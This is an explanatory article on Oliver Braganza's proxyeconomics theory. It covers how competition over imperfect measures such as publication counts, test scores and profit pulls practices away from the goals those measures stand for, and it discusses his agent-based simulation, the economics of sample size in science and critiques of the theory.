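# Braganza's proxyeconomics: how competition over proxy measures degrades the goals it is meant to serve

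## Proxies, goals and why competition drives them apart

Proxyeconomics is a theory about institutions that make people or firms compete and rank them by an imperfect measure. Universities rank researchers by publications, schools rank pupils by test scores, and markets rank firms by profit. Each measure stands in for something harder to observe. According to the theory, competition pulls people's ways of working towards the measure and away from what it stands in for. The Bonn neuroscientist Oliver Braganza set out the argument and a computer simulation in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). He says such measures are probably beneficial on the whole, and he thinks their dangers deserve study because institutions cannot in practice do without them.

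### Where the theory came from

Braganza, born in Fulda in 1984, studied human biology and molecular biomedicine in Marburg and Bonn. He wrote his dissertation at Bonn's Institute for Experimental Epileptology and Cognition Research and went on to investigate neural circuits. He came to the subject through his own profession, starting with "meta-science", the study of the academic system itself, as he explains in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview about a later paper. Many researchers feared that extreme competition was harming the quality of science. One puzzle was why samples have stayed small in some disciplines, even though researchers there have known since the 1960s that the usual samples are too small for accurate results and have complained about it ever since. Braganza thinks that selection by publication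 record is a key reason.

Braganza presented most of the theory's premises and a first simulation in a March 2018 working paper, *Proxyeconomics, An agent based model of Campbell's law in competitive societal systems*. He revised it in October 2019 and published the journal version in February 2022.

Campbell's law, which was in an earlier version of the paper's title, comes from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell. He claimed that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about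 university audits in 1997, gave it the wording now quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That wording is stronger than Braganza's argument requires. He told the University of Bonn that using a proxy creates pressure away from the goal, but does not necessarily make the measure useless.

### Proxy, goal and practice

Braganza uses "proxy" to mean the single scale on which a competitive system actually ranks its competitors, whatever inputs that scale combines. A hiring committee may weigh publications, grants and letters of recommendation, but it has to put the candidates in some order, and the proxy is whatever that order reflects. The theory therefore still applies when an institution adds more indicators. They can improve the proxy, but it remains distinct from the goal.

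The societal goal is what people have agreed that the system should achieve. Braganza leaves its content open and admits that defining it is often extremely hard. He still insists on assuming that one exists, because a proxy can only be judged inadequate relative to a goal. Sometimes people can identify the goal only by looking at where the proxy clearly fails. For example, a finding that nobody can replicate does not advance the goal of science, however that goal is defined.

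A practice is a way of working that people learn from one another. Examples include a laboratory's usual way of choosing sample sizes, a company's business model, and a professional norm.

Braganza illustrates the theory with five systems. (The impact factor in the science row is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive.)

| System | Societal goal | Proxy | Alleged corruption |
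|---|---|---|---|
| Science | True and relevant research | Publication count, impact factor | Findings that do not replicate |
| Medicine | Patient health | Patient numbers, profit | Bad care, overtreatment |
| Education | Knowledge and skills | Standardized test scores | Teaching to the test |
| Politics | Representation of voters | Publicity, votes | Populism, rule by lobbies |
| Markets | Subjective and objective well-being | Income, profit, GDP | Financial crises, global warming |

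The last column lists allegations of different kinds. In teaching to the test, effort visibly moves from the goal to the measure. A firm that burns coal at a profit hasn't gamed the measure, but profit leaves out the damage caused by burning the coal. Braganza can count both as "corruption" because he uses the word to mean the drift of practices towards the proxy, with or without dishonesty.

### The argument

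Stripped down, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A competitive system exists to serve a societal goal.
2. Ranking competitors takes a single scale, and limits of time, money and foresight keep that scale imperfect.
3. Whatever decides who wins becomes a target for the competitors.
4. Some practices raise the proxy more cheaply than they serve the goal.
5. Practices therefore drift towards the proxy.

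Proxies are imperfect measures of their goals. A journal editor cannot know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, so the publication counts that a hiring committee uses cannot reflect this either. Exams have a limited number of questions, and manuscripts have a limited number of reviewers. The resulting gaps are also systematic. Journals prefer positive findings to null results, which skews publication records towards positive findings, and quarterly earnings reports favour whatever pays off within the quarter. More generally, the people who build a proxy capture what they can quantify, so drift will tend towards neglect of whatever is hard to assess. That also makes the drift hard to document, and Braganza notes that much of the evidence for it comes from interviews, surveys and editorials.

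Competitors aim at whatever decides the winner, which is close to true by definition given what "proxy" means here. How strongly the proxy influences them is an empirical question. Braganza cites a finding that journal impact factors trigger a rapid and reliable reward signal in neuroscientists' brains. This suggests that researchers have internalized the target, though it doesn't show that they change their experiments to meet it.

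Competition over a proxy harms the goal mainly because some practices raise the proxy without serving the goal. If every way of raising the proxy served the goal equally well, competition would only do good. In his working paper, Braganza sorts practices by their effect on each. Diligent work helps both, and setting fire to the workplace helps neither. Other practices help one and harm the other. An unsolicited control experiment, or patient care that loses money, serves the goal but lowers the rank of whoever does it. Sabotaging a rival, overtreating patients or running a study with too few subjects to give a reliable answer raises rank but harms the goal, so a worse researcher can outrank a better one.

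Braganza expects ways to game a proxy to exist nearly everywhere and to multiply with complexity, because a more complex system offers more possible practices, with less predictable effects on proxy and goal. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of loopholes how much anyone gains by using them.

### Choosing the proxy and inheriting it

People may choose to pursue a proxy at the expense of the goal. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, for example, the teacher may spend more time on exam technique, which leaves less for other work. Economists analyse such conflicts with "multitasking" models, in which a worker can put effort into several tasks but the employer can reward only what is measured. The standard result is that employers should use weaker incentives when the measure is worse, and pay a fixed wage when it is worthless. Many employers do pay fixed wages, which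 was one of the puzzles that motivated these models and suggests that poor proxies are common in business.

Braganza takes from these models a competitor who weighs both success on the proxy and the goal for its own sake. Competitors often favor the proxy, he explains, because its rewards are concrete, immediate and personal, while harm to the goal is vague, distant and falls mostly on strangers, so people give it less weight. They may even have moral reasons to favor the proxy. A scientist tempted by a questionable method may be thinking of the employees whose salaries depend on the next grant, and Braganza suspects that many of us would consider using the method the more ethical choice in her position.

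Practices can also shift without anybody choosing it. In cultural evolution, a population's practices change because people copy successful competitors while unsuccessful ones drop out. This needs the same ingredients as biological evolution: practices vary, newcomers learn them imperfectly from established people, and some established people train more newcomers than others. The proxy plays the role of fitness. Suppose a professor builds her career on small, quick studies and trains a dozen doctoral students, who take her habits to their own laboratories. Small, quick studies then spread, though she and all her students may sincerely believe that this is how to do good research.

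This kind of selection does not depend on purpose. Cultural evolutionists treat that almost as a methodological rule and usually leave goals out of their models, as Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath did in their 2016 model of bad science. Braganza also keeps selection independent of purpose, but includes the goal in the motives of individual competitors and nowhere else.

The remedy depends on whether drift comes from choice or selection. An institution can counter drift by choice with softer rewards or an appeal to professional conscience. Selection works even if no researcher's conscience weakens, because those who refuse the shortcut publish less and lose their positions, leaving behind those who take it. Braganza built his simulation to test whether caring about the goal can withstand this selection.

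### Façades and honest signals

A cynic could reject the premise that the system exists for its stated goal. Successful scientists largely decide what counts as good science, so the winners under a proxy have the power to keep it in place. Perhaps a competitive system is just a power structure that reproduces itself, and "true and relevant research" is only what its leaders tell the public it is for.

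Braganza accepts much of this and responds by equating the public justification with the societal goal. A justification can help sustain an institution and still be the standard the institution ought to meet, and an institution that could not reproduce itself would not survive to serve any goal. He adds that how far the goal guides the institution depends on how seriously people take the problems with proxies.

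This reply is good enough for detecting drift, since we can measure how far a university has moved from its stated goal even if nobody there believes in that goal. But Braganza also relies on competitors who care about the goal to restrain the drift, so he needs evidence that people do care. Scientists and bankers report that competition keeps them from acting as the goal would require, and a substantial share of the general public feel that markets force them into work that does nothing for society's welfare. These are self-reports, and people have other reasons to complain about their jobs. But nobody resents being kept from a goal they don't hold, so the reports still count against the cynic's view.

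I would worry more about agreement.

Defining a goal as something people have agreed on works only where people agree. They may well agree about patient health, but they plainly disagree about what markets are for, and where they disagree, there is no single goal for profit to diverge from.

The premise about low-effort practices faces a different difficulty, because some signals are hard to fake. In his 1973 analysis of job-market signals, the economist Michael Spence assumed that more productive people find a signal easier to acquire. If able students find a degree easier to earn than weak students do, employers can learn something from degrees even though everybody would like to have one. If proxies generally worked this way, the easiest way to rise in the ranking would be to get better at what the proxy is meant to measure. Competitors would still aim at the proxy, but doing so would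 serve the goal, and competition would not drive the two apart.

Braganza's response is that nothing guarantees such honesty. Spence assumed the cost condition, and later signalling theorists concentrated on informative signals, tacitly assuming that markets weed out the rest. Whether anything weeds out the bad proxies of a whole society is a separate dispute. The response is fair, but a missing guarantee is not evidence that any particular proxy is easy to fake. Practices drift to the extent that there are easy ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, and whether there are has to be checked case by case. Often the answer will be mixed. For example, a carefully checked proof is very hard to fake as a sign that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving.

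### The angle between proxy and goal

Braganza represents how imperfect a proxy is as an angle. The proxy and the goal are two axes drawn from the same origin, and the angle between them, γ, is called the goal angle. A practice is a direction in this plane, and effort is the distance a competitor travels in that direction. Each unit of effort adds to the proxy or the goal the cosine of the angle between the practice and that axis. Competitors who work purely for the proxy travel along the proxy axis, so each unit of their effort produces 1 on the proxy and cos γ on the goal. The amount produced on the goal is the proxy fidelity, i = cos γ.

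| Goal angle γ | Goal value of one unit of purely proxy-oriented effort | What chasing the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | Serves the goal fully |
| 45° | about 0.71 | Serves the goal, with some waste |
| 90° | 0 | Leaves the goal untouched |
| 135° | about −0.71 | Damages the goal |

If γ is the angle between the goal and the proxy, a competitor who aims straight at the goal scores cos γ on the proxy per unit of effort. At 45° she scores 29 per cent less than if she had aimed the same effort at the proxy, and at 135° working toward the goal lowers her rank.

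A proxy with a low i can still be informative today. If the goal angle is 90° and everybody follows a practice exactly halfway between the axes, each unit of effort yields about 0.71 on both the proxy and the goal. The ranking by proxy then matches the ranking by goal perfectly, although i is zero. The match lasts only while everybody keeps to that practice. When some competitors turn towards the proxy axis, they rise in the ranking while contributing less to the goal, and an observer who had checked the correlation beforehand would have had no warning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it is why Braganza reads a small i as a sign that a proxy is corruptible rather than useless.

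The economists' advice about weak incentives follows from the same picture. Suppose a worker cares only about pay, earns s for each unit of proxy, and bears a cost of e²/2 for effort e. She puts all her effort into the proxy and sets e equal to s. This effort contributes s·cos γ to the goal. Subtracting its cost leaves a net benefit of s·cos γ − s²/2, which is greatest when s = cos γ. The best reward rate is therefore 1 for a perfect proxy, about 0.71 at 45°, and zero at 90°, where the employer should pay a flat wage. Past 90°, any reward for the proxy harms the goal.

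Braganza's 2018 working paper kept the axes at right angles and represented a perfect proxy by allowing only practices on the diagonal. The variable angle is neater, and it can also represent proxies whose pursuit damages the goal. It still leaves out anything that neither axis represents, such as the competitors' leisure. Braganza suggests that social systems may often be closer to 90° than to 0°, but he infers this from their complexity and has no measured angle for any of them.

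## The agent-based model and its locked-in state

An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates many individuals following simple rules, so that a researcher can observe the overall result. Braganza's model usually has 100 agents, each of which may stand for a person, a laboratory or a firm. In each time step, the agents first decide how hard to work, and then newcomers trained by winners replace some of the losers.

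### One time step

Each agent starts with a practice angle θ somewhere between the proxy axis and the goal axis. In the basic version she cannot change it. She also has a talent t, on average 10, which makes effort cheaper for her. In the first phase the agents take turns, in random order, to choose the effort e that gives them the highest utility U:

U = g·cos(γ − θ)·e + P − e²/t

The first term is the satisfaction an agent gets from her own contribution to the goal, weighted by her intrinsic motivation g. Other agents' contributions don't matter to her. The last term is the cost of effort, which quadruples when effort doubles.

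The payoff from competing, P, depends on the distance d between the agent's proxy score, cos θ·e, and the survival threshold. With competition at c = 0.6, the threshold is the score that separates the bottom 60 per cent of agents from the rest. An agent above it receives d^0.88, and an agent below it receives −2.25·d^0.88. An agent ten points above the threshold therefore receives 7.6, while one ten points below receives −17.1. The exponent 0.88 and the factor 2.25 come from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. The exponent makes each further point count for slightly less, and the factor makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

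Each agent adjusts her effort step by step instead of solving this equation. She considers eleven possible changes, from −10 to +10, and picks the best one given everyone's current scores. The threshold moves as the others respond, so she has to reconsider at the next step.

In the second phase, each agent below the threshold loses her position with probability p, usually 0.1, so a persistent loser lasts about ten steps. A randomly chosen winner then passes her practice angle to a newcomer, with a small random change (a standard deviation of 2°). The goal plays no part in either step. The newcomer's talent is a new random draw, so only practices can accumulate changes over the generations.

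Suppose the goal angle γ is 45°, every agent has a talent of 10, and each needs a proxy score of 10 to survive.

| Practice angle θ | Effort needed | Cost of effort | Contribution to the goal | Cost minus intrinsic reward, if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 22.5° | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 45° | 14.1 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

For the same effort, an agent who aims at the goal contributes twice as much to it as one who aims at the proxy, but she needs twice as much effort to reach the same rank. If agents don't care about the goal (g = 0), the one aiming at the proxy (0°) is best off. If they do (g = 1), the one aiming between the proxy and the goal is best off, which matters a great deal in the long run.

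### The first hundred steps

Braganza started with a goal angle of 45° and agents who care only about competing (g = 0). He ran the model ten times for each level of competition, with 100 steps per run.

More competition raises the threshold, so agents work harder to clear it, which raises it further. Some fall so far behind that catching up is no longer worth the effort, and they cut back. Most of the others end up just above the threshold, where an extra point counts for less than half as much as it does just below. The population splits into agents who work hard and agents who have given up. Braganza did not design the model to reproduce this split, but experimenters have seen it among human subjects in contests.

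When competition is weak (c = 0.1), the agents with the most goal-oriented practices work hardest, because they need more effort to reach the same score and can still do so. When competition is strong (c = 0.9), they are among the first to give up, even if they are talented. Some of these agents contribute more to the goal than many of the winners.

The proxy still partly works as intended, since talented agents score higher and are more likely to keep their positions. But agents with low practice angles also score higher, and they pass their practices on. The average practice angle starts at 22.5° and falls, and it falls faster under stronger competition. That difference in speed is largely built into the model, because Braganza made the number of dismissals proportional to c. With his usual settings, about one agent loses her position per step at c = 0.1 and about nine do at c = 0.9.

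After 100 steps, both proxy and goal performance are best near c = 0.6. Below that level agents have too little reason to work, and above it too many have given up. Discouragement explains most of this pattern, because the best level is still about 0.7 when no agent loses her position. Agents also become less happy as competition rises. At c = 0.9, up to 90 per cent of them are below the threshold at any moment, and average utility is negative. Braganza takes this to mean that an institution would have to pay a higher fixed wage or accept a distressed workforce.

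With a worse proxy, an observer who trusts the ranking will choose too much competition. At a goal angle of 90°, proxy scores still peak near a competition level of c = 0.6, but the goal is best served at a much lower level. Past 90°, competition can substantially harm the goal. Giving the agents some intrinsic motivation then helps the goal but can lower proxy scores, so a manager who looks only at the scores might conclude that intrinsic motivation hurts performance.

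### Lock-in

Braganza then gave the agents a moderate intrinsic motivation, g = 1, and ran the model for 10,000 steps. Practices still drifted towards the proxy but stopped short of it. The average practice angle settled at a similar value for every level of competition, and competition affected only how soon the population reached that value. The best level of competition fell to about c = 0.2. Above that, practices were much the same, but agents worked less and were unhappier.

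The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 reflects both longer runs and a higher g. The October 2019 revision of Braganza's working paper allows a fairer comparison. With g = 1 and 100 steps, goal performance stopped improving at about c = 0.4, although judging by proxy scores would still give 0.6. So the extra time seems to account for about half of the drop.

Ten thousand steps is also a very long time. At c = 0.6, each position changes hands about 600 times on average, far more than in the lifetime of most institutions. Practices settle before the end of the run, but Braganza considers the first hundred steps more relevant to how a system behaves over time. Real systems keep changing, and they may slowly detect and remove corrupted practices.

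In the model's final state, which Braganza calls lock-in, practices continue to favour the proxy even though every agent values the goal and knows how little she contributes to it.

The drift stops because agents who drift too far find their work so pointless that they don't do enough of it to survive, even though an agent at 0° needs the least effort to reach any given score. To score 10, the agent at 0° bears a cost of 10 and gets back only 7.1 in satisfaction, so the prospect of winning has to make up the other 2.9. For the agent at 22.5°, it has to make up only 1.7 (see the last column of the table above).

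The agents also do not drift back. An agent who turned all the way to the goal would have to cover 5.9 and would probably lose to colleagues who had not turned. If agents with the same practice all turned together, they could keep their ranks and each contribute more for the same effort. The 2019 revision compares such situations to public goods dilemmas, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each individual does better by holding back.

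### A simpler version of the argument

A simplified calculation, which is not in Braganza's paper, indicates where the drift should stop. Replace the prospect-theory payoff with a fixed reward k for each unit of proxy score. Each unit of effort then brings an agent

A(θ) = g·cos(γ − θ) + k·cos θ

and she works until another unit would cost more than that, which happens at e = t·A(θ)/2. Her proxy score is therefore

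(t/2)·A(θ)·cos θ

Selection favours the practice angle with the highest score. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

tan 2θ = g·sin γ / (g·cos γ + k)

If g is zero, so is θ, and practices drift all the way to the proxy, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which had no intrinsic motivation. If g is positive and the proxy is imperfect, the best angle is also positive. Near the proxy axis the cosine is almost flat, so a small turn towards the goal barely lowers the score per unit of effort, but it makes the work noticeably more satisfying, so the agent does more of it. For γ = 45°, g = k = 1 and t = 10, the numbers are as follows.

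| Practice angle θ | Effort chosen | Proxy score | Contribution to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The proxy score is highest at 11.25°, so selection would move the population to that angle. The formula does not include competition c, which fits Braganza's finding that the final angle is similar at every level of competition.

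The calculation also shows that conscience has a limited effect. However large g becomes, 2θ never exceeds γ, so selection keeps practices at least as close to the proxy as to the goal. Goal orientation survives here only to the extent that it raises the proxy score by making people work harder.

Matters improve if agents can choose their practices. An agent who chooses θ for herself wants the most satisfying work, so she maximizes A(θ) rather than her score. The result is

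tan θ = g·sin γ / (g·cos γ + k)

The right-hand side is the same as before, so the angle exactly doubles, whatever the values of g, k and γ. In the example it rises from 11.25° to 22.5°. Braganza tested this in the full model by letting agents adjust their practice angle as well as their effort at every step, and he reports an angle about twice as high. The population also settled almost at once, and the agents' choices effectively overrode selection.

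Agents who are free to choose their practices still stop well short of the goal, because they also want to win. Lock-in therefore doesn't result only from the basic version's assumption that agents are stuck with the practices they inherit.

### What holds up and what doesn't

Braganza varied one setting at a time, then repeated this from different starting values, in over 100 additional runs. The goal angle and intrinsic motivation determined where practices settled. Competition and the probability of dismissal determined how fast they got there, while the number of agents and the spread of talent mostly affected how much the results varied. The size of the random changes in practice mattered only when every agent started out fully goal-oriented. Without any random changes in that case, selection had no differences in practice to act on, so practices stayed where they were.

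Braganza also tested a version in which every winner simply received 1 and every loser −1, because prospect theory describes people and may not fit laboratories or companies. Agents worked less, but the same factors determined the final angle. Another version chose winners in proportion to their proxy scores and replaced randomly chosen agents, and all the main results held.

Combining this second selection rule with a linear payoff changed the results more. Agents no longer split into hard workers and those who had given up, and no intermediate level of competition was best any longer. Drift still stopped at a comparable angle. Lock-in is therefore better supported by the model than the advice to keep competition moderate, which depends on how people respond to falling behind. Experiments with human contests support that advice, since effort usually peaks at intermediate levels of competition.

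None of these checks measures how far practices have drifted in any real institution. Braganza did not fit the model to data, and he says that nobody knows how strong moral motives are compared with competitive ones, particularly among working professionals. Their relative strength affects where practices settle. In the 2018 version of the model, which had a goal angle of 90°, practices settled at about 30°, but when Braganza tripled the weight of competition, they settled at about 20°. The simulation supports the claim that conscience can stop the drift, but Braganza chose the value g = 1 himself.

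The model also assumes that the proxy never changes and that every agent knows what her work contributes to the goal. Both assumptions are doubtful. Real institutions revise their criteria, and past winners often do the revising. The working paper limits the goal to what agents could privately know, but it also cites experiments in which rewards biased the evidence people gathered. If people who drift also stop noticing what they are neglecting, the satisfaction that halts the drift will weaken.

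Finally, every agent has the same g, the measure of how much she cares about the goal. Braganza notes that real people differ and that the model could easily include this. Including it might change the result, though. In the simplified calculation, caring more about the goal raises an agent's score, but an equal increase in k, her desire to win, raises it more. If newcomers inherited their teachers' ambition along with their practices, selection would favour the ambitious, and the final angle would fall.

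### Three levers

An institution can improve the proxy, reduce competition or strengthen intrinsic motivation. Braganza says that none of these is a silver bullet.

Improving the proxy is the most reliable remedy, and Braganza thinks institutions should do it wherever possible. They can change how the measure is produced, for example through better peer review, or penalize specific practices that exploit it. In the simplified calculation with γ = 45° and g = k = 1, practices end up about 34° from the goal, and halving the goal angle cuts this to about 17°. But at some point the benefit of further improvement no longer justifies the resources it takes.

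Reducing competition slows the drift, which gives an institution time to find and fix the weaknesses of its proxy, but in the basic model it does not change where practices end up. Less competition also makes agents happier, and very low competition may be best for the goal when the proxy is poor and nobody can improve it. An institution can reduce competition with a partial lottery, in which chance decides some of the outcomes.

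The model may also leave out a benefit of diversity. *The sterile society*, a 2026 paper on "hyperselection", accepts that optimizing proxies brings real and often substantial gains in efficiency, but argues that intense optimization becomes self-defeating in systems that need diverse ideas and strategies to work well in the long term. Braganza's agents get no credit for being different from one another, and selection makes them more alike. In runs of the 2018 version where no new practices were introduced, strong competition eventually left a single practice in the whole population.

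Braganza treats the strength of intrinsic motivation, g, as the product of how much people value the goal and how well they know what their actions do for it. Awareness campaigns could therefore help, as could a humanities education that teaches people to consider value that institutions cannot measure. In the simplified calculation, doubling g brings practices only about 4° closer to the goal, while letting people choose their own practices brings those practices about 11° closer with no increase in g. The 2019 revision suggests that training in good research practices could give scientists more of this freedom by enabling them to consciously depart from their field's questionable norms.

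## What the theory explains in science and markets

Most of the evidence for proxyeconomics comes from science, where published papers record the sample sizes that researchers chose. For markets, Braganza has an argument and some examples, but much less data.

### Bad science without cheats

Braganza built on *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), in which Smaldino and McElreath modelled laboratories that differ in how rigorously they work. Rigour takes time, so careful laboratories publish less. Laboratories that publish a lot leave more successors that work the same way. Nobody in the model cheats or even responds to incentives, but rigour declines over the generations and the share of false findings rises. Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it.

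As Braganza points out, the result depends on the central assumption that some practice can always raise output while reducing rigour. If that is true and only output counts, decline is close to inevitable. The simulation shows that science can get worse without bad scientists, but it can't show whether selection, rather than ignorance or deliberate choice, produced the small samples in real journals.

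### Why small studies pay

In *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, Braganza (2020) worked out how many subjects a scientist would use if she cared only about income. The scientist compares two groups and can publish only if the difference between them is statistically significant. The model therefore treats journals' preference for positive findings as an absolute rule, which Braganza admits is an oversimplification.

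Her profit from a study with s subjects in each group is

profit = IF × [0.05 × (1 − b) + power × b] − s

IF is the grant income that a publication brings, expressed as the number of pairs of subjects it would pay for. The variable b is the share of hypotheses in the researcher's field that are true. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect, and it rises with the number of subjects. The 0.05 is the conventional rate of positive results when there is no real effect. The expression in square brackets is her chance of getting a publishable result, whether true or false.

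Extra subjects help her only when the hypothesis is true, because false positives occur 5 per cent of the time however many people she recruits. In one of Braganza's examples, a publication pays for 200 pairs of subjects and real effects are half a standard deviation in size. Putting these values into his formula gives the following profits.

| Subjects per group | Power | Profit if 20% of hypotheses are true | Profit if 50% are true |
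|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 34% | 2 | 19 |
| 45 | 65% | −11 | 25 |
| 64 | 80% | −24 | 21 |

If 20 per cent of hypotheses are true, the most profitable study is the smallest the model allows, and only about a third of the positive findings from such studies are true. A researcher who used 64 subjects per group would reach the 80 per cent power that researchers generally aim for, and 80 per cent of her positive findings would be true, but she would lose money on every study.

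Choice and selection lead to the same sample sizes in this model, so we cannot tell from sample sizes alone which is at work.

### Two peaks

As b rises, the most profitable sample size jumps from tiny to large within a narrow range, so few studies should have intermediate statistical power. Braganza drew 1,000 combinations of effect size, grant income and b from each of several distributions. He matched the effect sizes to published data, but the true distributions of the other two are unknown. The distribution of power had two peaks every time, one very low and one high. When he assumed that most hypotheses were unlikely to be true, between 26 and 40 per cent of positive findings were true, which is a rough upper limit on the share that would replicate.

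He then compared his predictions with what one might expect of scientists who choose sample sizes on scientific grounds.

| | Scientists maximize income | Scientists follow scientific grounds | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely hypotheses | Smaller samples | Larger samples | Smaller samples in prestigious journals |
| Small effects | Smaller samples | Larger samples | Larger samples |
| More grant income per publication | Larger samples | No difference | No direct evidence |
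| Distribution of power | Two peaks | One peak near 80% | Two peaks |
| Replication rate | Below 50% | Above 50% | 11% to 62% |

The finding about prestigious journals is the most telling, because those journals scrutinize papers more closely and should, if anything, insist on larger samples. Braganza takes it as support for the theory because these journals favour novel and therefore unlikely claims. But editors who simply like striking results could produce the same pattern. Small studies that reach significance usually exaggerate the effect, so a disproportionate share of striking results comes from small studies.

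The same exaggeration may explain why one prediction appears to fail. Published studies with small samples report larger effects, the opposite of what the model implies, but they would do so even if every study measured the same true effect. The prediction has no support so far, but Braganza suggests testing it by comparing effect sizes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies, with the sample sizes of the original studies.

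Braganza considers the two peaks in the distribution of studies' statistical power well corroborated. But researchers had already reported them by 2017, so the model explains a known pattern rather than predicting a new one. The peaks also have a simpler explanation. Power flattens out near 5 and 100 per cent, so if true effects vary enough, studies will bunch at both ends even if every laboratory uses the same sample size.

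The replication rates fit the theory only loosely. Two teams from the pharmaceutical industry reported rates of 11 and 22 per cent, a project in psychology 36 per cent, and two projects covering economics and other social sciences 61 and 62 per cent. Braganza suggests that fields differ in the share of their hypotheses that are true. This is reasonable, but until somebody measures that share, the explanation could fit almost any replication rate. Even if only one hypothesis in ten is true, 64 per cent of positive findings are true when every study has 80 per cent power, so low power must also contribute to the rates below half.

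As a proper test, Braganza proposes fitting this model and its rivals to observed distributions of statistical power, then checking the values of b, effect size and income that each fit implies. Even a success would leave part of the later theory untested. The scientist in the 2020 model has no intrinsic motivation, so the model can be used to study the proxy's influence on her behaviour but not whether conscience would stop her from drifting away from the goal.

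### Paying for null results

If economic conditions keep samples small, changing those conditions should enlarge them. In the model, funders can do this directly by supporting more confirmatory research, in which hypotheses are likely to be true, or by raising the grant income that each publication brings. Braganza also discusses a proposal by Christian Utzerath and Guillén Fernández for a separate confirmatory branch of science with secure funding.

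The third remedy makes some negative findings publishable. A scientist who finds no significant effect runs a second test, called conditional equivalence testing, to see whether her data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If they do, she can publish. Small studies can rarely rule out such effects, so large samples become profitable even for hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. In one setting, where a publication pays for 100 pairs, effects are large and at most a fifth of hypotheses are true, power at the most profitable sample size rose from 20 to 100 per cent.

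How much this remedy helps depends on which effects count as large enough to matter. If any effect smaller than the expected one counts as negative, at least 90 per cent of published findings are true unless grant income per publication is low. This figure includes correct negative findings, so it can't be compared with the earlier 26 to 40 per cent. When one hypothesis in ten is true, only 69 per cent of positive findings are true even with perfect statistical power. If only effects below half the expected size count as negative, the gains are smaller, and in Braganza's main example the best sample size does not change. The remedy also requires journals to publish negative findings and funders to reward them, which Braganza expects to be difficult.

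Demanding stronger evidence without increasing funding could backfire. Braganza found that lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would make many fields run at a loss, particularly those that test hypotheses unlikely to be true.

Samples can grow without any of these reforms. Kai Sassenberg and Lara Ditrich found that samples in social psychology became larger between 2011 and 2016, while self-report measures and online studies became more common. Larger samples went with lower costs per subject. Braganza counts this as indirect support for his model, in which cheaper subjects have the same effect as a higher income. But any researcher on a budget would recruit more subjects if they became cheaper, and a cheap questionnaire may be a worse measure of what she wants to know.

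### Everyone gains from the impact factor

Watve (2024) argues in *Proxy failure in academia*, a commentary on a later article by Braganza and three colleagues, that small samples are only part of the problem. Journals gain prestige from citations, and researchers gain from publishing in prestigious journals. Reviewers can press authors to cite the reviewers' own work. Universities and funders can evaluate candidates without reading their work. Each group therefore has a reason to keep the others relying on the proxy, and commercial publishers profit from all of them. Eventually, people in a field may treat papers and grants as the goal itself.

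People other than successful scientists also have an interest in keeping a poor proxy in place, and such interests could explain why it survives even without lock-in.

Watve's main example is type 2 diabetes, where he says that huge research spending has failed to prevent or cure the disease or reduce deaths from it. This is overstated, since the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths by about a third among patients who also had cardiovascular disease in the 2015 EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial. In his commentary, Watve illustrates a plausible mechanism but does not test it.

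In their reply to commentators in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) accept that academia deserves more attention. But they distinguish proxies that get worse because people pursue them ("closed" failure) from proxies that were poor for other reasons ("open" failure). Publishers' profits belong in the open category, since nobody in science pursues them as a measure of knowledge. The distinction matters for policy because relying more heavily on a proxy may help when the failure is open but tends to make a closed failure worse.

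### Profit as a proxy for welfare

Profit carries information about the welfare that markets are supposed to serve, because a firm normally has to offer something that customers value at more than it costs to make. But profit gives more weight to rich customers than to poor ones, and it leaves out damage to bystanders.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for relying on prices anyway. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he pointed out that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people. Much of it concerns local, temporary circumstances, and no planning office could collect it in time. Prices let people act on this knowledge without pooling it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know why.

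Braganza accepts this argument that prices gather information better than planners can, but prices can still leave things out. The price of tin reflects the miners' wages but not the damage the mine does by polluting a river, unless the law makes the owners pay for it.

Economists would call the polluted river an externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the transaction. Externalities explain global warming at least as well as proxyeconomics does, and Braganza would describe the standard remedy, a tax on emissions, as improving the proxy. His theory could add a prediction about change over time. Under strong competition, firms should get steadily better at finding profits that do nothing for welfare, and firms that refuse to look for them should disappear. Braganza's examples, financial crises and global warming, illustrate this prediction but do not test it. A test would compare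 similar industries under strong and weak competition over many years.

### Addictive goods

Purchases can also be a poor measure of the buyer's welfare. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, discusses products that manufacturers engineer to be addictive. The brain uses dopamine signals to learn which actions are worth repeating. This system evolved where resources were scarce, and products designed to trigger dopamine release can keep people consuming even when this harms their health. Sacco objects that many regard the resulting sales as a legitimate market response, or even as an improvement in welfare. He wants economists to replace utility maximization with models of how the body anticipates and balances its needs.

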